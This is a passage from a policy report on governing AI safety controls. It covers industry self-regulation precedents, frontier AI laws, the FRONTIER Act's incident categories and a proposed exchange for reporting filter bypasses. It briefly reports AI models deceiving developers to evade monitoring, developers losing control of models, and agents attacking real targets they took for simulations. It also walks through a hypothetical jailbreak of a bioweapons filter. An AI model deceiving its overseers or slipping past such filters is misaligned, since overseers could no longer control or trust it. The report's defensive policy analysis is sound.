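| FINRA (US stockbrokers) | Mostly not, by law | FINRA's examiners | Money, or its right to trade | Yes, the SEC |
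| Responsible Care in the 1990s (US chemicals) | Yes | Mostly the companies themselves | Very little | Not for the scheme itself |
| Payment card security standard | Not if they take cards | Assessors they hire, or themselves | Money, or its right to take cards | Not in most places |

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most encouraging case. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared another accident could end nuclear power for all of them. It sends teams to inspect every plant, grades what they find and compares the grades at private meetings of chief executives. In the 1980s it repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then pressed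 the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply after INPO began its work, but the government was tightening its own rules at the same time, so the drop can't all be credited to INPO. INPO's job was also easier than SAFA's would be. Most utilities then had regional monopolies, so they could share their mistakes without losing customers to each other. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

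FINRA has stronger formal powers than INPO but a more disputed record. According to Kahn, a former FINRA head of enforcement said its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. A consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that deserved it.

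Responsible Care shows that an industry code can be ineffective without penalties. The American chemical industry adopted the code in 1988, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They found no sign that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. A 2013 study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. Members could benefit from the code's reputation whether or not they followed it. Neither study covers the period after the industry began requiring outside certification.

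The payment card standard is the closest of the four to a list of technical controls. The big card networks wrote it and can enforce it because shops need their permission to take cards. But a shop usually chooses its own assessor, and a certificate covers only the shop's compliance on the day of the assessment. The retailer Target said it had been certified in September 2013, but hackers began stealing about 40 million customers' card details from it that November.

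The four cases fit the payoff table well, but they are too few to prove which feature matters most. INPO worked best. Its members couldn't easily leave, didn't inspect themselves and knew a regulator could close their plants. FINRA's record suggests that these features aren't enough if breaking a rule costs less than following it. The card standard has real penalties but weaker checks, while Responsible Care originally had no real penalties or checks.

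Under the reported plan, no regulator would back SAFA, and its membership, inspections and penalties are undecided. At present it looks more like Responsible Care than INPO. The threat of government action might partly make up for this, since the US government showed in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw a model. But that order was improvised, so a company can't easily tell which standard would protect it from the next one.

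### Tampering with the standard itself

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the body meant to regulate them. For a technical standard, this is a form of tampering, and a well-protected filter does not prevent it.

Suppose a large provider's filter lets 2% of attempts through, so it fails the 1% limit in our catalogue entry. The provider persuades the standards committee to count an attempt as successful only if the answer contains complete instructions. If a third of the successful attempts meet the new definition, the measured rate falls to about 0.7% and the filter passes. The filter is as weak as before, but the signatures, logs and attestation are all in order, and an honest auditor would approve it.

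A company can also capture a standard by making it too expensive for others to meet. If testing costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 25% at one with $20 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need for a complicated certification process. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He too has a commercial interest, but his question about who gets to write the rules is fair.

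Companies can sway an industry body's standards by packing its votes. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical pipe wanted to keep a plastic rival out of a widely used building code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and the plastic pipe lost by four votes. The association's own rules had not prevented this, but in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the US Supreme Court held that such conduct could break antitrust law.

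The usual remedy is a board with an independent majority, as Hassabis suggests. The body could also protect a standard with the kind of change control used for a filter. It would publish every proposed change and name the company behind it. Before a vote, its staff would recalculate earlier test results under the new wording and publish which products would go from failing to passing. In the example above, the published results would show that one provider passed only because of the new definition.

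Government supervision adds another check, but it can also be influenced. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. These are good reasons to publish the supervisor's decisions too, though they don't show that anyone altered a test.

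### Developers that publish their weights

A body run by closed-model companies could easily write rules that open-weight developers can't meet, such as a duty to monitor every user. If open-weight developers stay outside SAFA at first, they won't help write the standard that may later apply to them.

Hassabis's plan would give developers of open models seats on the board, which is a partial answer. But the seats would give them little influence if they were always outvoted, and the most important of these developers are Chinese companies that may not want a seat. The plan's second stage would cover foreign companies that sell in the United States, though Kahn notes that it wouldn't stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own use.

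Leaving open-weight developers out altogether would still be worse, because attackers can choose which models they use. SAFA should invite these developers while the rules are in draft.

### Penalties without a government

A private body can publish a company's failures or expel it. Publicity may work on a company with a reputation to protect, but expulsion is a weak threat if non-members can sell the same product. Card networks' penalties are effective because the networks control card payments, which every shop needs.

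AI has a few similar bottlenecks. Cloud companies could refuse to host models that fail, but Google, one of the largest cloud companies and a founder of SAFA, would then be deciding whether to refuse service to its own competitors. Insurers could charge the developers of those models more. OpenAI suggests that federal agencies should not use frontier models that nobody has evaluated, which would give companies a strong reason to take part.

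Having many standards bodies may also weaken enforcement. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists many groups the company takes part in, including the Frontier Model Forum and the new Appia Foundation, which plans to turn existing standards into criteria that assessors can check. If several of these bodies issue certificates, a company can choose the easiest one to get. 李 quotes a person involved with the Frontier Model Forum who doubts that another organisation will solve the problem, because companies and politicians sometimes create new bodies mainly to respond to public concern.

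### Would it break antitrust law?

The more harshly a standards body treats companies that fail its tests, the more it resembles competitors shutting out a rival. US courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against the damage to competition, so an agreement on how to test a biological weapons filter is probably lawful if the process is fair. An agreement to delay products or slow development is much riskier legally, because it limits what customers can buy. Hassabis's body might make both kinds of agreement.

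The Straits Times reports that Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Amodei's 12 September call for a slowdown. Agreeing with a competitor in public isn't the same as making a deal with one. But SAFA would bring several of these leaders' companies together to negotiate rules, so it would need to be careful about discussing the pace of development.

In its June blueprint, OpenAI asked policymakers for "legal certainty" so that developers can work together on safety, for example by sharing test methods and lessons from incidents. Congress could pass an exemption from antitrust law, or regulators could publish guidance on what companies may agree to. Guidance seems better for a testing standard, because an exemption broad enough to remove every doubt could also protect the kind of vote-packing that kept plastic pipe out of the building code. American law already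 limits the damages a standards body may have to pay if its process is open and balanced, but this limit doesn't cover the companies that take part.

Guidance would offer less protection for a coordinated slowdown or for penalties that keep a competitor off the market. FINRA can expel a broker with little risk of an antitrust suit because Congress gave it that role and the SEC supervises it. SAFA would lack that protection, so its members could face a lawsuit whenever they acted against a rival.

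## Binding law and incident reporting

A law can bind companies that choose not to join an industry body, whose rules apply only to its members. Several laws now cover the safety of frontier AI. Most of them require a company to publish a plan and follow it, but let the company decide how strong the controls in the plan have to be.

### Laws that governments have already passed

The EU AI Act does the most to regulate the controls themselves. It puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries that risk. These providers must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the serious risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a provider to add safeguards or withdraw a model.

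A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise that their safeguards will withstand jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning and that, in most cases, outside evaluators will test the model. A company with an ineffective filter would break that promise, even if it had followed its own plan exactly. But the code has no numerical pass mark, so each company sets its own limits for acceptable risk and justifies them to the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

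California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that promised little could probably obey the law with weak controls, as long as it kept its promises and described them honestly. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as in California |
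| What they must do | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who checks | The AI Office, with outside evaluators under the code | The state attorney general; no compulsory audit | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
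| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois has its own law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related.

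The European, Californian and New York duties in the table apply to the model's developer. They may cover the supplier of our chat service's model, but they don't require the chat service to run its weapons filter. China's requirements for public AI services do apply to companies like the chat service.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill that Trahan's office summarises is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with sponsors from both parties. It would create three groups of developers, each with the duties of the groups above it in this table as well as its own:

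| Developer | Who belongs to the group | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

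The annual audit applies only to companies that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A company that spent $5 billion on training but sold almost nothing would therefore be exempt, although its models might be as dangerous as any other company's.

The auditor examines whether a company has followed its framework, while the verifier examines whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The bill defines this standard as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying it requires judgement, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same filter. Each verifier would also propose its own benchmarks when it applied for a licence. Unless the government made these benchmarks consistent, a company could look for a verifier whose tests its filter already passed.

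Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments, which could make controls more uniform. The requirements could set the hours of adaptive testing, define a successful attack and specify how to report wrongful blocks. This power could matter more for shared, tested controls than anything else in the bill, but that would depend on how the Under Secretary used it.

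Verifiers would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so the company couldn't soften it first. The company would have 14 days to explain its response to the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether it considered the response adequate. Later regulations would determine when corrective action is mandatory, so a company that responded to every report on time but changed little might avoid a fine.

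Some of the bill's provisions address the problems in METR's review of Anthropic and in the Gujarat experiment. A company could redact what it published, but it would have to justify each redaction and give the Under Secretary the full text. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like a back-check. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. But companies would still choose and pay their auditors and verifiers. Although the bill forbids making an auditor's pay depend on the result, an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year would still have an incentive to reach a result the company likes.

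### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term roughly means a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. This power would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

An order would first be provisional, for up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and someone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. For breaches of the bill's reporting and verification duties, the usual maximum is $1 million per violation per day.

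An order could also depend on whether specified safeguards were in place. For example, the Secretary could allow a model to run only behind a particular filter. This is the bill's clearest case of the government requiring a specific control, and it would apply only in an emergency.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An improvised order like the one against Fable 5 in June would be unenforceable if it rested on those grounds. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders and give them a better idea of what they had to fix. The bill would do less about models people had already downloaded. An order could cover altered versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them.

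None of this is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and no vote had been reported by early December. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, writes that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and, after the break-in at Hugging Face, to add wording on containment. The bill requires a framework to cover the security of model weights, but it doesn't mention the sandboxes that hold agents during a test.

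Even if Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, large developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The deadline for hiring verifiers would be a year after the government licensed the first one able to do the work, so probably also in 2028.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

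The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act before a court reviews the final order. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win in court first. The company had good reason to want that, since the government had forced it to withdraw a model in June on evidence the company thought was weak. But a court hearing takes time, and the government might have to reveal sensitive evidence about a weapon to win it. A provisional order that expires after 45 days seems a better compromise, provided a company can get a quick hearing.

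The critics also have a point that a government can't easily remove an evaluator caught cheating if evaluators don't need a licence. A licence doesn't make an evaluator honest, though, as Gujarat showed.

Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws, which could leave a gap in incident reporting.

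### The failure that nobody has to report

Reporting matters more when companies share a control, because when one company finds a flaw, all of them can fix it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that flaws in one general-purpose system are often present in similar ones. The attacks that worked on several companies' models in 2023 and 2025 support this.

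Yet *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The paper counts as incidents both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't.

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them.
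2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer would have 72 hours to report any of these, or 24 hours to tell the police if someone's life was in imminent danger. The list is broader than California's, which counts stolen weights or loss of control only if somebody is hurt. The summer's break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control under the federal bill, though the text doesn't define the term.

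A broken filter isn't on the list, so none of the four descriptions would fit if the chat service's filter let through detailed weapons advice that nobody used. Anthropic's eleven months without biological filters on its contractor platforms might not have counted either, because nobody took the weights and the company found no clearly concerning misuse. The company might have mentioned the missing filters in the quarterly risk summaries that large developers would have to file, but only if it knew about them.

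The same bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to report incidents, including a "material failure of a safety mitigation", but would not itself require developers to report such failures. States could still regulate companies that only deploy models, so they could write a rule for our chat service but not for its supplier. Adding failed safeguards to the federal list of reportable incidents would be an easy correction.

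Informal channels fill some of this gap. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary sharing, in which a developer might brief competitors or the government on early findings. According to Forum slides, its members share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, but the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. This sharing helps leading developers more than small application providers. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026), which lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system and is meant to send the report to everyone affected. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports.

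### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A more ambitious plan comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia assembled in July. In *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, Muncaster (2026) noted that some well-known names were absent at its launch. The alliance had more than 120 members by August, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

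The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the Open Secure AI Alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn affected organisations and look for controls that keep failing. Contributors to the draft include Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, which recently dealt with such an incident. In early September, the Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

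The draft bases the duty to report on what happened, regardless of what the AI system was trying to do. According to the AI company TinyFish, mistaking a real system for a simulation does not excuse a failure to report under the draft. That rule is sensible after a summer in which agents attacked real targets they took for simulated ones. The draft also covers near misses, which is just as useful. A company that catches a bypass in its own testing learns as much about the filter as one that reads about it in the news, and it has less to fear from reporting the bypass because there is no victim.

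It is less clear whether SAFE would cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Axios describes the reports as covering cyber incidents that involve AI agents, while the Linux Foundation describes a broader scope that includes safeguard failures. For SAFE to help repair shared filters, the final text should explicitly include failed safeguards.

### A filter failure, day by day

Suppose the chat service rents its filter from a vendor that supplies nine other services. On Monday 1 March 2027 it discovers that disguised requests for help with a biological weapon are getting past the filter, and that one user has already received a detailed answer. If SAFE covered this failure, the deadlines that TinyFish and Cybersecurity Dive report would work out as follows:

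| Deadline | What SAFE would expect | At the chat service |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Tell affected organisations | It tells the vendor and the nine other services |
| 72 hours: 4 March | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | Nothing to send, because the bypass exposed no customer data |
| Four business days: 5 March | File a confidential report with the exchange | It sends the filter's version and settings, the logs and an account of how staff found the problem |
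| 30 days: 31 March | Publish preliminary findings, subject to security and other limits | It describes the type of failure but not the wording that worked |
| 90 days: 30 May | Give the status of the repair | It reports how the repaired filter did in a new adaptive test |

The confidential report would start a review of the whole system. SAFE's reviewers would look at the model, safeguards, tools, the software's operating environment, monitoring, the work of staff, and anything from suppliers. This guards against blaming the part that failed most visibly.

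At the chat service, for example, the reviewers might find that the classifier still recognised the disguised requests as suspicious. But a January update from the vendor had lowered all scores, and the chat service had kept its old threshold of 0.5. Nobody had repeated the tests after the update. Training the classifier on the user's messages would have stopped that one attack but left the threshold too high. The other nine services may have kept their old thresholds too.

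SAFE could then publish a recommended configuration and a test that any of the vendor's customers could run. The Linux Foundation mentions both kinds of output. They would give ten companies a better control after one company's mistake, which a report that goes only to a regulator might never do.

### Who should hear about a flaw first?

An early warning helps other companies repair a flaw, but it may also tell attackers that the flaw exists. A rough way to compare the options is to multiply the chance that attackers know about the flaw by the number of days before every service has repaired it. With invented numbers:

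| Who hears | Chance that attackers know | Days until all ten services have a repair | Expected days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the chat service | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| The vendor and its customers, in confidence | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Everybody | 100% | 7 | 7 |

On these figures, a confidential warning is best, and even full publicity is better than silence. The calculation understates the harm of publicity because it doesn't count how many more attackers would try the method. It may also understate the harm of silence, because in our example a user has already found the bypass, which makes the chance in the first row 100% and the expected exposure 60 days.

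The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking the details, telling ten organisations carries about a 10% risk of a leak. Telling 120, roughly the size of the Alliance, raises it to about 70%. The working details of the attack should therefore go only to companies that can use them to fix something, and other members should get a general description.

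Open-weight models may stay exposed indefinitely, because downloaded copies remain unrepaired. Publishing an attack method would therefore mostly help attackers. A general warning could still help companies that host the model, because they can add a filter in front of it.

Under SAFE's 30-day deadline, companies could withhold details for security reasons, but a company might use the same exception to hide an embarrassing mistake. Someone at the exchange should see the unredacted findings and decide whether the exception applies.

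### Why a company might not tell

Aviation is the usual model for this kind of system. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot has filed a report.

TinyFish points out that SAFE offers no such immunity. The draft would have companies preserve prompts, records of what an agent did, and notes of human decisions. It also states that regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights. A lawyer suing a company could ask for all of these records. Companies might respond by reporting late or admitting as little as possible in their reports.

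Full immunity would be a mistake, though. A pilot who reports an error usually risks only a personal penalty, while an AI company might use immunity to escape claims from people it had harmed. A narrower protection would keep the report itself out of court but leave the underlying logs available. Near misses could get stronger protection, because nobody has a loss to sue over. Either protection would need a law, since an industry group can't grant immunity.

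TinyFish also complains that SAFE has no independent organisation to hold the data. The draft proposes neutral governance, so the complaint amounts to saying that nobody has set it up yet. A pilot writing for CircleID adds that companies close to the leading AI markets would shape SAFE's categories and habits during its trial phase, and that people from other countries should take part from the start. Including them would be fairer and could also help SAFE's members learn of failures sooner. A filter that fails in Swahili may be noticed first in Kenya, and reports could reach SAFE late if it has no members there.

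### Beyond one country's borders

National laws apply to foreign companies mainly through their sales. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. Companies sometimes follow the rule everywhere, as Anthropic did with its text watermark. But a developer that stays out of the European market can ignore the Act, and a flaw in its model may still affect people in Europe.

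Governments have so far done little together to close this gap. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU issued a statement calling for international oversight, but it created no inspector, common test or penalty. The statement may help diplomats start negotiations, but an assessor could not use it to rule that a filter is inadequate.

The more recent Dumfries House Principles are no more binding. King Charles brought people from the AI sector together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) reports that the text was developed in confidential discussions afterwards. The foundation published the ten principles on 4 December. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those who helped draft them, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026).

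Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) concludes that the principles are not legally binding. They carry no penalties, and the foundation says they aren't meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Thesis9 thinks people could still cite them against the companies later. That would work better if the promises were specific, because it is much easier to prove that a company has broken a promise to keep successful attacks below 1% than to prove that it has failed to serve "human dignity".

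Countries might agree more easily on an international incident exchange than on international limits. Countries that disagree about which answers a chatbot should refuse can still warn each other that a widely used filter has stopped working. However, they would have to tell each other about flaws that haven't been repaired, and some of them run state hacking groups that would want to exploit those flaws.
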